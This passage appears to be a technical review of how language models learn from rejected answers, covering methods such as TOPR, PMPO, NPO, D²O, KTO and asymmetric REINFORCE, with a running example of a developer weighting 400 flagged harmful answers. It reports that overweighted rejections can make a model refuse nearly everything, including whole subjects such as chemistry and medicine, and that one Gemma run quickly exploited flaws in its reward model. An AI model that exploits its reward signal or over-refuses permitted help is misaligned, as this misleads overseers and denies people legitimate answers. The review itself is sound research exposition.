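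Accepting the safe answer has a different effect. After one step of size 1, the probabilities are 0.283 for refusal, 0.564 for safe help and 0.153 for the harmful answer. If the same step also rejects the harmful answer, they are 0.360 for refusal, 0.587 for safe help and 0.053 for the harmful answer.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the term "squeezing effect" for the flow of probability to the most likely answer, and proves that the effect is stronger when the rejected answer is already unlikely. Suppose the harmful answer has a probability of 0.1%, with refusal and safe help still in a ratio of five to three. One step then lowers the probability of the harmful answer by less than 0.1 percentage points, but lowers that of safe help from 37.5% to 31.8%. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect in a simple softmax classifier, without a language model, and proposes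 shrinking the update on rejected answers that are already unlikely. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single words to whole answers.

### A loss without a floor

The loss for accepting an answer with probability $\pi$ is $-\log\pi$, which cannot fall below zero. Its gradient on the answer's logit has size $1-\pi$, so the push fades as the answer becomes likely. The loss for rejecting an answer is $\log\pi$, which falls towards minus infinity as $\pi$ approaches zero. Its gradient also has size $1-\pi$, so the push grows as the answer becomes unlikely and stays near full strength long after the answer is too rare to matter. It is 0.8 at a probability of 0.2 and 0.999 at a probability of 0.001.

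Whether this does damage depends on where the answers come from. If the model writes fresh answers throughout training, which is called on-policy training, a harmful answer with probability π appears in only that share of the samples. The average push is then $\pi(1-\pi)$, which falls from 0.16 to 0.001 in the same example. Because the push fades, some methods can learn from freshly sampled wrong answers alone. A logged rejection, by contrast, is used again in every pass through the data, however unlikely it has become. The 400 rejections in the running example came from the model the developer is now training, but they become less representative of its current answers as training changes it.

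Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, showed that pushing bad answers down can quickly ruin a model. REINFORCE is a reinforcement learning algorithm that raises the log-probability of each answer in proportion to its reward, and lowers it if the reward is negative. The team had Llama 3 8B write 16 solutions to each of 7,473 grade-school maths problems, gave correct solutions a reward of 1 and incorrect ones −1, and trained the model on them for one pass without a KL penalty. With plain REINFORCE, accuracy improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of the model's solutions no longer contained a final answer in the required form.

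Le Roux and colleagues' remedy, TOPR, multiplies the gradient of each rejection by the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability under the model that wrote it, capped at 1. In the three-answer case, the ratio after one step is 0.068/0.2, so the second step would be about a third as long as it would be without the multiplier. Acceptances keep their full weight, which lets the model recover a good answer that has become unlikely. They prove that the training objective is then bounded. The bound disappears if the multiplier has any fixed minimum above zero.

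TOPR was more accurate than DPO and plain REINFORCE in this test. It was also much more accurate than training on the correct solutions alone, which was stable but discarded what the incorrect ones could teach. Le Roux and colleagues then varied the balance between the two by subtracting a constant $c$ from every reward, which gives correct solutions a weight of $1-c$ and incorrect ones $1+c$. If a share $p$ of the solutions is correct, their share of the total weight becomes

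$$\tilde p=\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)(1+c)}.$$

With $p=0.5$ and $c=0.8$, correct solutions have a weight of 0.2 and incorrect ones 1.8, so the correct solutions' share of the total weight, $\tilde p$, is 10%. Accuracy was highest when this share was 10% to 20%, both on these problems and on harder competition problems. Accuracy fell markedly when the share was above 50%.

To apply that balance to the running example, the developer would have to give each flagged answer a weight of about 1,000 to 2,200, if all unflagged answers were treated as acceptances. The maths results don't justify such a weight, because a program can check the answer to a maths problem and incorrect solutions are plentiful, whereas the developer has only 400 flags and a quarter of them are wrong. The results do show that rejections can deserve most of the weight when their labels are reliable and the loss is tapered.

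### How much repulsion a model can take

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, analysed what happens when training reuses the same rejections indefinitely. Let $p$ now stand for the total weight of the acceptances and $q$ for that of the rejections. As long as $q$ is smaller than $p$, a stable resting point can exist, but it lies beyond the point that the acceptances alone would give. If $m_+$ is the average accepted answer and $m_-$ the average rejected one, training settles at

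$$m_+ + \frac{q}{p-q}\,(m_+-m_-),$$

provided that the model can represent that point.

Suppose answers lie on a scale of caution, where accepted answers average 0 and rejected ones average −1. If rejections have half the weight of acceptances, the model settles at 1. If they have nine tenths of the weight, it settles at 9. With equal weights, it drifts without settling, and when rejections outweigh acceptances, there is no stable point.

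Balancing the classes in the running example took a weight of 249 on each flagged answer, which makes $q$ equal to $p$, the point where stability ends in this analysis. That weight was defensible for a classifier, whose loss has a minimum whatever the weights, but for a language model trained on raw rejections it removes the only thing that stops the drift. The analysis also applies to one prompt at a time. If a prompt has a rejected answer but no accepted one, nothing directly counters the rejection, whatever the totals for the whole dataset, and only parameters shared with other prompts can limit its effect.

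Some repulsion from rejected examples is useful. In a synthetic task where the best action lay beyond the accepted examples, giving rejections more weight first raised the reward above what training on acceptances alone achieved, then lowered it, and finally caused collapse. Huo and colleagues traced the collapse to rejected actions that the model had already become unlikely to take. Removing those rejections prevented it, while removing rejections still close to the model's behaviour made little difference. The actions in this task were continuous, so the push grew without limit as the model moved away from a rejected action. In a language model, the push on a logit cannot exceed 1, but it persists even as the rejected answer becomes unlikely.

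DRPO pushes a rejected answer down at full strength until the answer's probability falls below a threshold, then rapidly weakens the push. The paper that proposes DRPO tests it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic on four given numbers. A small Qwen model was trained repeatedly on a fixed set of correct and incorrect solutions. With DRPO, it solved 15.7% of new puzzles within eight attempts. It solved 14.4% with a variant of TOPR, which also tapers the push, and the same share with asymmetric REINFORCE, which rebalances the two kinds of feedback. With DPO, it solved 8.5%, and only 66% of its answers were valid expressions, compared with over 99% for DRPO. DRPO's advantage over the TOPR variant is small, but both methods and asymmetric REINFORCE avoided the breakdown seen with DPO.

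### Why rejections alone need a KL term

A KL term keeps the probabilities of the other answers from drifting, whereas tapering weakens old rejections. *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) derives such a term from first principles in a method called PMPO.

They start from the distribution that the model ought to learn. Let $g(y)$ be the probability that answer $y$ is good. The ideal model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,g(y)$, which keeps the reference model's good answers in their existing proportions and drops the bad ones. In the three-answer case, this means 0.625 for refusal, 0.375 for safe help and 0 for harm. To fit the trained model to this target, the developer maximises

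$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,g(y)\log\pi_\theta(y).$$

With acceptances alone, this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on good answers. To use rejections, Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace $g(y)$ with $1-b(y)$, where $b(y)$ is the probability that the answer is bad. The sum splits into two:

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\;-\;\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,b(y)\log\pi_\theta(y).$$

The first part equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ plus a constant. The second lowers the probability of bad answers. Let $Z'$ be the share of the reference model's answers that are bad. Dividing everything by $Z'$ turns the second part into an average over rejections and gives the KL term a strength of $1/Z'$. This strength differs from prompt to prompt, and PMPO replaces it with a single constant β. Adding the acceptances, with a weight α between 0 and 1, gives the full objective:

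$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{acc}}[\log\pi_\theta]-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{rej}}[\log\pi_\theta]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The KL term has the two models in the opposite order from the penalty in the first section. It averages over the reference model's answers, so it penalizes the trained model heavily for making any of them very unlikely, including safe, helpful ones.

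In the three-answer case, $Z'$ is 0.2, so β should be 5 according to the derivation. The table shows the probabilities that the model approaches when trained on the rejection alone, for several values of β.

| β | Refusal | Safe help | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.111 |

Without a strong enough KL term, the model always refuses. At a β of 2, the harmful answer disappears, but the model refuses more often than it should. At 10, the KL term also preserves some of the harmful answer's probability. If the reference model gave the harmful answer only 1% of the time, the exact value of β would be 100. Rare harms therefore need a stronger KL term, which is awkward for a developer who has to choose a single β for all prompts.

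Each of the first two terms is an average over its own set of examples, so α weights the averages rather than individual examples. If the developer in the running example used the unflagged answers as acceptances and set α to 0.5, each rejection would count as much as 249 acceptances, which is the same as class balancing. Making each rejection count as much as 50 acceptances would require an α of about 0.83. Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggest starting at 0.5 when both kinds of feedback are equally reliable, and recommend raising β as rejections get more of the weight.

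In one experiment, a robot arm learned to stack objects from camera images. The dataset contained 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them bad, and a separately trained model labelled the steps in the first 40,000 as good or bad.

| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all attempts | 24 |
| Acceptances alone | 27 |
| Acceptances and imitation | 26 |
| Rejections and imitation | 77 |
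| All three | 93 |

A model that imitates every attempt learns the bad ones along with the good, and training on the rejections removes the bad behavior. The accepted steps alone were too few to learn from. This resembles training on a chat log of mostly unmarked answers, where a few flags show what the model should unlearn. But Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they built the dataset to make the effect strong, and bad attempts made up far more of it than the 1% of answers that are harmful in the running example.

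The language model experiment used Gemma 2B and 500,000 chat prompts. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and a reward model ranked them. The top two were treated as accepted and the bottom two as rejected. The model learned faster from both kinds together than from either alone, and the results were competitive with DPO. The run with both kinds was also the quickest to exploit flaws in the reward model, after which GPT-4 rated its answers lower. Training on rejected answers alone worked only when β exceeded $1-\alpha$, which is 1 in this case. With accepted answers alone, β did not affect stability.

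Huo and colleagues derive a matching condition in a different way. In their analysis, a KL pull towards the reference model restores stability when its strength exceeds $q-p$, which is again the total weight of the rejections when there are only rejections. Raising that weight without raising the KL strength may therefore make stable training unstable. The Gemma runs used equal numbers of good and bad answers that the model had just written, so they don't show how well the method works with a few hundred old flags.

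### Bounding the loss

A developer can also change the loss so that it has a minimum. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, did this for unlearning, which aims to make a model forget particular training data, such as private information. The usual method, gradient ascent, minimises the raw log-probability of the unwanted text. Their loss, NPO, is the DPO loss without the preferred answer. If $s$ is the unwanted answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, the loss is

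$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+s^\beta).$$

The negative preference optimization (NPO) loss approaches zero as the unwanted answer's probability falls to zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2s^\beta/(1+s^\beta)$, where $s$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability before training. This factor starts at 1. When the answer is a tenth as likely as before, the factor is 0.18 if β is 1, but still 0.89 if β is 0.1. A small β therefore gives little protection against pushing the answer down too far, and as β approaches zero the method becomes gradient ascent.

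Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO) on a model that had memorised biographies of 200 invented authors. Under gradient ascent, the model's performance on everything else soon dropped to zero and it wrote gibberish. Forgetting improved briefly, then got worse too. NPO produced more sensible outputs, and their theoretical analysis showed it moving towards collapse exponentially more slowly. Combined with training on the data to be kept, NPO was the first method to give reasonable results when the model had to forget half of the invented authors, while earlier methods already struggled with a tenth.

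That combination matters because a bounded loss limits how hard training pushes a bad answer down but doesn't control which answers gain the lost probability. In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) direct that probability toward answers the model writes itself. They argue that people recognise harmful answers more reliably than good ones, and that the preferred answers in safety datasets are sometimes toxic. Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D²O), keeps only the human-labelled rejections. It compares the implied reward of each rejected answer with the average implied reward of 11 generated answers to the same prompt, and trains the model to widen the gap. Averaging reduces the influence of any harmful generated answer.

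The experiment applied the method to Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, using about 14,000 prompts. Separate reward models scored harmfulness and helpfulness on arbitrary scales, and GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with those of the original model.

| Method | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Wins against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.36 | −11.86 | |
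| Gradient ascent | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20% |
| DPO, one human-labelled pair per prompt | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32% |
| DPO, all human-labelled pairs | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40% |
| DPO, human rejections and generated answers | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52% |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 62% |

D²O reduced harmfulness the most, although it used far fewer human labels than DPO on the full dataset. It also made the model less helpful. DPO trained with the same rejected answers and generated answers lost almost no helpfulness, so the choice between the two depends on how much the developer values reducing harm relative to preserving helpfulness.

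The method still relies partly on positive guidance. When Duan and colleagues generated the comparison answers, they added instructions to the prompts, including moral ones, to make the answers more diverse and less harmful. Without these instructions, the harmfulness score was 1.09, hardly better than the original model's. Without any generated answers, which leaves an NPO-style loss, it was −0.91. In a test on a different model, replacing the generated answers with better ones that GPT-4o had checked barely changed harmfulness (−15.13 to −15.35) but raised helpfulness from −2.16 to 0.78. In these experiments, most of the reduction in harm came from the rejections, while good answers determined how useful the model remained.

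### When pairs push the good answer down too

DPO pairs each rejected answer with a preferred answer to the same prompt, but this doesn't guarantee that the preferred answer gains probability, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two implied rewards. If the preferred answer's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.3 while the rejected answer's falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the loss improves, even though the model now gives other answers 65% of the time instead of 40%.

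In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". They produced it by training on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", shifted probability towards "No" and "Never".

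This can't happen in the three-answer case, where each answer has its own independent logit and a step on a pair always raises the preferred answer. In a real model, a word's logit depends on how well the word's vector matches the model's internal vector for the text so far. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so pushing one down also lowers the other. The step then follows the difference between the two vectors, which may happen to point toward a word with the opposite meaning.

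For longer answers, Razin and colleagues predict the problem with a similarity score called CHES. If $H^+$ is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the words of the preferred answer and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected answer, the score is

$$\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2.$$

A high score means that the model represents the two answers in similar ways.

They then used DPO to teach two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. On SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training for safety had moved probability from refusals to harmful answers. This could happen when a training pair consists of two differently worded refusals. Pushing down the worse one also makes refusals in general less likely, and answers that comply become more likely.

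Removing the pairs with high similarity scores prevented the fall, and worked better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term for the preferred answers. Such pairs would do more damage at a higher weight, so a developer should look for them before giving safety data more weight.

Later work tries to reduce displacement by changing the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence behind DPO with other measures of distance and derives a condition that any such measure must meet to limit displacement. Meeting the condition may not be enough, but a loss that met it did reduce displacement in experiments. The problem also occurs in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several sampled answers against each other. *ANCORA* (2026) explains how it can happen when training penalises only a few incorrect answers. The whole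 penalty falls on those samples, so the model learns to avoid them in particular instead of the wider class of bad answers, and correct answers with similar internal representations become less likely too. A developer who puts a large weight on 400 rejections concentrates the penalty in the same way.

### Which rejections teach the most

If pushing down an unlikely answer mainly squeezes the alternatives, the most useful answers to reject should be bad ones that the model might give. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, also links squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already ranks well below the preferred one. DPO gives pairs with easy negatives less weight, but often still too much.

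Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, measured how much plausibility matters. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B to give correct answers to ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, and another copy to give wrong ones. At test time, they subtracted the second copy's log-probability for each option from the first copy's and chose the option with the highest result. Both copies learn by raising probabilities, so this design avoids the problem that training can push a log-probability down without limit.

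Accuracy was 60% before training and 66% after training on 6,615 correct answers. Adding the copy trained on wrong answers raised it to 81%. Most of the gain came early, with accuracy rising nearly 15 percentage points as the number of wrong answers grew from 64 to 128. Replacing the copy trained on correct answers with the original model gave similar results.

The experiment compared three sources of wrong answers. A near miss was one of the question's own wrong options, such as "salt water" for a question asking which substance is a compound. An irrelevant answer came from another science question, and an unrelated one, such as "is playing the piano", came from a different test. Near misses helped most, but unrelated text still brought accuracy to about 70%. The copy of the model trained only on correct answers had hardly lowered the probability of plausible mistakes, which explains why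 near misses helped so much.

The method only chooses between given options and can't easily write answers, so its results are limited evidence that a few hundred rejections can do more than thousands of acceptances. The second copy may also have learned what wrong options in such tests typically look like, which would help with new questions from the same test but not with harmful answers in conversation.

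Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested plausible mistakes as negative examples for models that write full solutions. They trained a separate model to produce maths solutions with convincing reasoning and a wrong final answer, then used these as the rejected answers in DPO. For comparison, they also used ordinary wrong solutions. The models they trained with DPO had already undergone reinforcement learning.

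| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary mistakes | Plausible mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 |

The scores are the published averages, which seem to divide the sum of seven test scores by eight. Dividing by seven would raise every average by a seventh without changing the order. The abstract gives an average improvement of 2.03% over the starting models, but the averages in the table imply relative gains of only 1.0% to 1.7%. Training on plausible mistakes therefore helped only slightly. Training on ordinary mistakes did clearer harm, making all three models worse and the smallest much worse.

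A near miss, such as a fluent answer about paracetamol with one wrong figure, is a more informative rejected answer than crude instructions for poisoning someone, which the model would hardly ever write. But if the preferred answer differs only in that figure, the model may represent the two almost identically, and Razin and colleagues found that such pairs cause the most likelihood displacement. Before training, a developer can check for uninformative rejected answers by computing how likely the model is to give each one, and for the risk of displacement by computing how similarly the model represents the rejected and preferred answers. Neither Hamdan and Yuret nor Di and colleagues tested harmful answers, so how close a harmful near miss should be to its safe counterpart remains an open question.

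## How much weight rejections get in training on approvals and rejections

A log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rarely contains both a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, so the developer has to choose how much the rejections count in total. KTO, which Ethayarajh and colleagues designed for single labels, gives approvals and rejections separate weights and includes a rule for setting them. Reinforcement learning experiments on mathematics problems provide more evidence about weighting, but their results seem to conflict. In some, training is stable only if correct solutions carry most of the weight, while in others a model learns well from its mistakes alone.

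### The KTO loss

KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimization. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people judge an outcome against a reference point, are less sensitive to changes farther from that point, and usually feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. KTO's loss function can have all three features.

The outcome is the log ratio $r$ between the trained model's and the reference model's probability of an answer, which is the implied reward without the factor β. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the two models, or the average log ratio over answers that the trained model writes. The losses are

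$$\lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\big]\ \text{ for an acceptance,}$$

$$\lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))\big]\ \text{ for a rejection.}$$

The letters D and U stand for desirable and undesirable, and the two λs are example weights. The loss on an acceptance falls as the answer becomes more likely relative to the reference point, and the loss on a rejection falls as the answer becomes less likely.

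The reference point $z_0$ discourages crude solutions, because if the model makes an accepted answer more likely in a way that raises the log ratio of its answers in general, $z_0$ rises too and the loss hardly changes. Computing $z_0$ exactly would mean sampling new answers at every step, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it. They match each prompt in a small batch with the answer to another prompt, average the log ratios, and replace a negative average with zero. Training treats this estimate as a constant, so $z_0$ only determines where the loss levels off and doesn't pull the model back towards the reference model as a KL penalty would.

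With $s=\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))$, the push on an answer's log-probability has size $\lambda\beta s(1-s)$. It is strongest at the reference point $z_0$ and fades in both directions, so KTO doesn't push indefinitely as a raw rejection loss does. The fading is slow, though. With $\beta=0.1$ and $z_0=0$, a rejected answer that has become 22,000 times less likely still receives 79% of the maximum push. But when the researchers removed the fading by replacing the logistic function with a straight line, the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6 to 6.1.

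The weights also set a threshold. Take a group of answers that the model can't tell apart, a share $p$ of which are rejections. The average loss is

$$\lambda_D(1-p)(1-s)+\lambda_U\,p\,s.$$

This is a straight line in $s$, so its lowest point is at one end. Training pushes the whole group down if $p$ exceeds $\lambda_D/(\lambda_D+\lambda_U)$ and up otherwise. With weights of 1 and 50 the threshold is 1/51, the same as Elkan's.

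If the model can fit the data perfectly, the effect of the weights can still fade in long training, because the loss has an exponential tail like an ordinary classifier's. But a weight of 50 now amounts to a shift of $\ln 50/\beta$ in the log ratio, which is 39 when β is 0.1, compared with 3.9 for the classifier, so the effect should last much longer.

### The rule for unequal numbers

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

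$$1\le\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\le\frac32,$$

where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of acceptances and rejections. The acceptances then have between one and one and a half times the total weight of the rejections. In PMPO's terms, this is an α between 0.5 and 0.6.

If the developer in the running example treats all 99,600 unflagged answers as acceptances and sets $\lambda_D$ to 1, the rule puts $\lambda_U$ between 166 and 249. The upper end is class balancing, which implies that one harmful answer is as bad as 249 wrongful refusals. A developer who considers one harmful answer as bad as 50 wrongful refusals would choose a weight of 50, less than a third of the lowest value the rule allows. The weights differ because the rule is based on general benchmark scores, not on how bad each kind of error is.

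If each rejection counts 166 to 249 times as much as an approval, training pushes a group of answers down once the share rejected passes a threshold between 0.4% and 0.6%. Reviewers rejected 4.6% of the answers on chemistry and medicine, so a model that received only the subject as input would learn to avoid all such answers, as the crude classifier with balanced classes did.

Such large weights also make training uneven. With batches of 32 examples, the size used in the KTO experiments, 88% of them would contain no rejection. In a batch with one, a weight of 249 would make the rejection count eight times as much as the other 31 examples combined. Developers commonly cap the size of each update (gradient clipping), which could cancel part of the weight.

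### What the KTO experiments tested

To compare weights, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for one epoch on UltraFeedback, a collection of paired answers. They split each pair into an acceptance and a rejection, giving equal numbers of each, and kept $\lambda_U$ at 1.

| $\lambda_D$ | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K (school maths) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.3 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
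| 0.5 | 30.5 | 47.0 | 32.2 |
| 0.75 | 50.6 | 52.0 | 30.3 |
| 1 | 52.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 |
| 1.33 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 32.8 |
| 2 | 45.3 | 43.0 | 32.1 |

Weighting acceptances and rejections equally gave the best results in reasoning and maths. Giving rejections twice the weight of acceptances left the model far worse at reasoning than before training. But a $\lambda_D$ of 1.33, which is within the recommended range, also lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score by seven points, and the programming scores show no clear trend. The range is therefore a rough guide, and none of these tests measures harm.

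In another experiment, the researchers discarded up to 90% of the acceptances before training Llama-7B, leaving as few as one acceptance for every ten rejections, and raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate. GPT-4 still judged the model better than one trained with DPO.

This run made acceptances scarce, whereas the running example has 249 acceptances for every rejection. The two cases differ because a heavily weighted acceptance moves probability to an answer known to be good, while a heavily weighted rejection moves it to whichever answers the model already gives high probability. Ethayarajh and colleagues mention that, on data drawn from three other collections, a 4:3 ratio of total acceptance weight to total rejection weight worked best whether acceptances or rejections were in the minority. This implies that they tried scarce rejections too, but they give no scores for those runs.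 On UltraFeedback, a ratio of 1:1 worked best. In the running example, a 4:3 ratio would mean a $\lambda_U$ of 187.

The researchers also tested KTO on rejections that have no accepted counterpart. They trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, and kept only one answer to each prompt, which removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those in the collection in 63% of cases, compared with 65% for KTO on all the data and 60% for DPO. The margins of error are almost four points, so the three results are hard to tell apart, but KTO clearly doesn't depend on having both an accepted and a rejected answer to the same prompt.

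For tasks such as preventing toxic answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that giving rejections more total weight than acceptances may work better. In the running example, $\lambda_U$ would then exceed 249. They do not test this suggestion, and the drop to 30.5 in the table suggests that it could lower the score substantially.

### Favouring successes when the answers are old

In reinforcement learning on mathematics, a program checks each final answer, so correct and incorrect solutions serve as acceptances and rejections with reliable labels. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to balance the two when the solutions come from another model, usually an older version of the one in training. Their update follows the direction

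$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r(y)-V)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big],$$

where μ is the model that wrote the solutions, π is the model in training, and $r$ is now the reward. The constant $V$ is the baseline. If correct solutions have a reward of 1 and incorrect ones −1, a correct solution has a weight of $1-V$ and an incorrect one $1+V$, so a lower baseline favours successes.

When a model trains on its own fresh answers, the baseline makes no difference to the average update, because the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over those answers is zero. With another model's answers this no longer holds. Arnal and colleagues proved that, if every answer has its own logit and $V$ is below μ's average reward, training converges to

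$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \mu(y)(r(y)-V)-\tau\big)}{V^\mu-V},$$

where $V^\mu$ is that average reward and τ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-answer case from the previous section, suppose that refusal and safe help both have a reward of 1 and the harmful answer has a reward of −1. The average reward is then 0.6, and the formula gives these results.

| Baseline | Weight of an acceptance | Weight of a rejection | Refusal | Safe help | Harmful answer |
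|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.733 | 0.267 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The harmful answer disappears at every baseline, even when rejections have no weight, because training on acceptances alone eventually removes any answer they don't contain. Giving rejections more weight only removes the safe help as well. At a baseline of 0.6 or more, the model generally ends up with a single answer. Acceptances and rejections have equal total weight at exactly 0.6, which is also the point where stability is lost in Huo and colleagues' analysis.

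The theorem describes the end of training, which takes longer to reach with a very low baseline. In a test with 100 slot machines, Arnal and colleagues repeatedly trained a model and then used it to collect the next round of data. With a baseline slightly below the average reward, the model learned quickly but settled on a worse choice than it did with lower baselines. With a baseline at or above the average, it got stuck in the first round.

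The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems at high school level. An older copy of the model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the researchers replaced it with the current version every 250 steps. The baseline was the average reward of the eight solutions plus a constant shift. Training was stable with negative shifts, and accuracy tended to rise as the shift approached zero, but accuracy collapsed at zero or above. It collapsed in all seven runs with a shift of zero, while seven runs with a shift of −0.1 were steadier. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, gave similar results.

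On a problem that the model solves half the time, a shift of −0.1 gives each correct solution a weight of 1.1 and each incorrect one 0.9, a ratio of 1.2. For problems solved between 20% and 85% of the time, the ratio of total weights stays between 1.2 and 1.4. This is within KTO's recommended range, although the losses differ.

A fixed baseline shift can't be reused unchanged on a log with few rejections. With rewards of 1 and −1, the average reward in the running example is 0.992. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 gives each acceptance a weight of 0.108 and each rejection a weight of 1.892. Each rejection then counts as much as 17.5 acceptances, which is roughly a tenth of the ratio KTO's rule recommends, and the acceptances have 14 times the total weight of the rejections. To keep the total weights within KTO's range, the shift could be at most 0.004.

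*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) includes a separate test of asymmetric REINFORCE on old solutions. The method averaged 48.4 over seven maths benchmarks, compared with 46.4 for GRPO. It scored lower than GRPO on the AMC 2023 and both years of the AIME competition tests, and higher on the other four benchmarks. The benefit of favouring successes therefore varied by benchmark, even with data from the same source.

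### Learning from failures alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the two signals in training on a model's own fresh solutions. For each problem, their weighted loss is

$$-\lambda\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi(y)\;+\sum_{y\ \text{incorrect}}\pi(y).$$

The weight on successes is λ. Setting it to 1 gives ordinary REINFORCE, and setting it to 0 leaves only the penalty for failures. The weighted version set λ to 0.1, so each failure counted ten times as much as a success. Another version trained on successes alone. *AGPO* (2026) writes the same method with log-probabilities in place of probabilities, and gives correct solutions a reward of λ and incorrect ones a reward of −1.

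The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from MATH, with eight new solutions to each problem in a batch. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the model solved at least once, given either one attempt or 256.

| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 | AIME 2025, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes alone | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
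| Failures alone | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Weighted, λ = 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

With a single attempt per problem, penalising failures worked about as well as rewarding successes. The two methods differed when the model had many attempts. The model trained only on successes then did worse than before training, because it had concentrated on a few ways of solving each problem. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the ten-point gap at 256 attempts comes from three of them, but the same pattern appears on MATH.

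Zhu and colleagues explain the result with the softmax calculation from the previous section, in which the probability taken from a rejected answer goes mainly to likely alternatives. In mathematics, a well-trained model's likely alternatives often include the right continuation, so rejecting a wrong answer tends to make the right one more likely. Updates also stop once the model no longer makes the mistake. Rewarding a correct solution, by contrast, lowers the logits of every alternative, including other correct ones.

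A second model, Qwen3-4B, had already learned to reason at length in one mode, and the researchers trained it in another that skips this reasoning. Penalising failures alone raised its single-attempt score on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% of the reasoning mode. Rewarding successes alone didn't help. Zhu and colleagues recommend the weighted method for models that already know the task well.

### Does the source of the answers explain the difference?

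Arnal et al. and Zhu et al. both used MATH problems, models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and eight solutions per problem, so task and model size alone can't explain the conflict. The most obvious difference is that Arnal et al. trained on solutions up to 250 steps old, while Zhu et al. trained on fresh ones.

Theory supports this explanation. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, show that lowering the baseline by an amount $d$ on old data adds

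$$d\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[\nabla\log\pi(y)]$$

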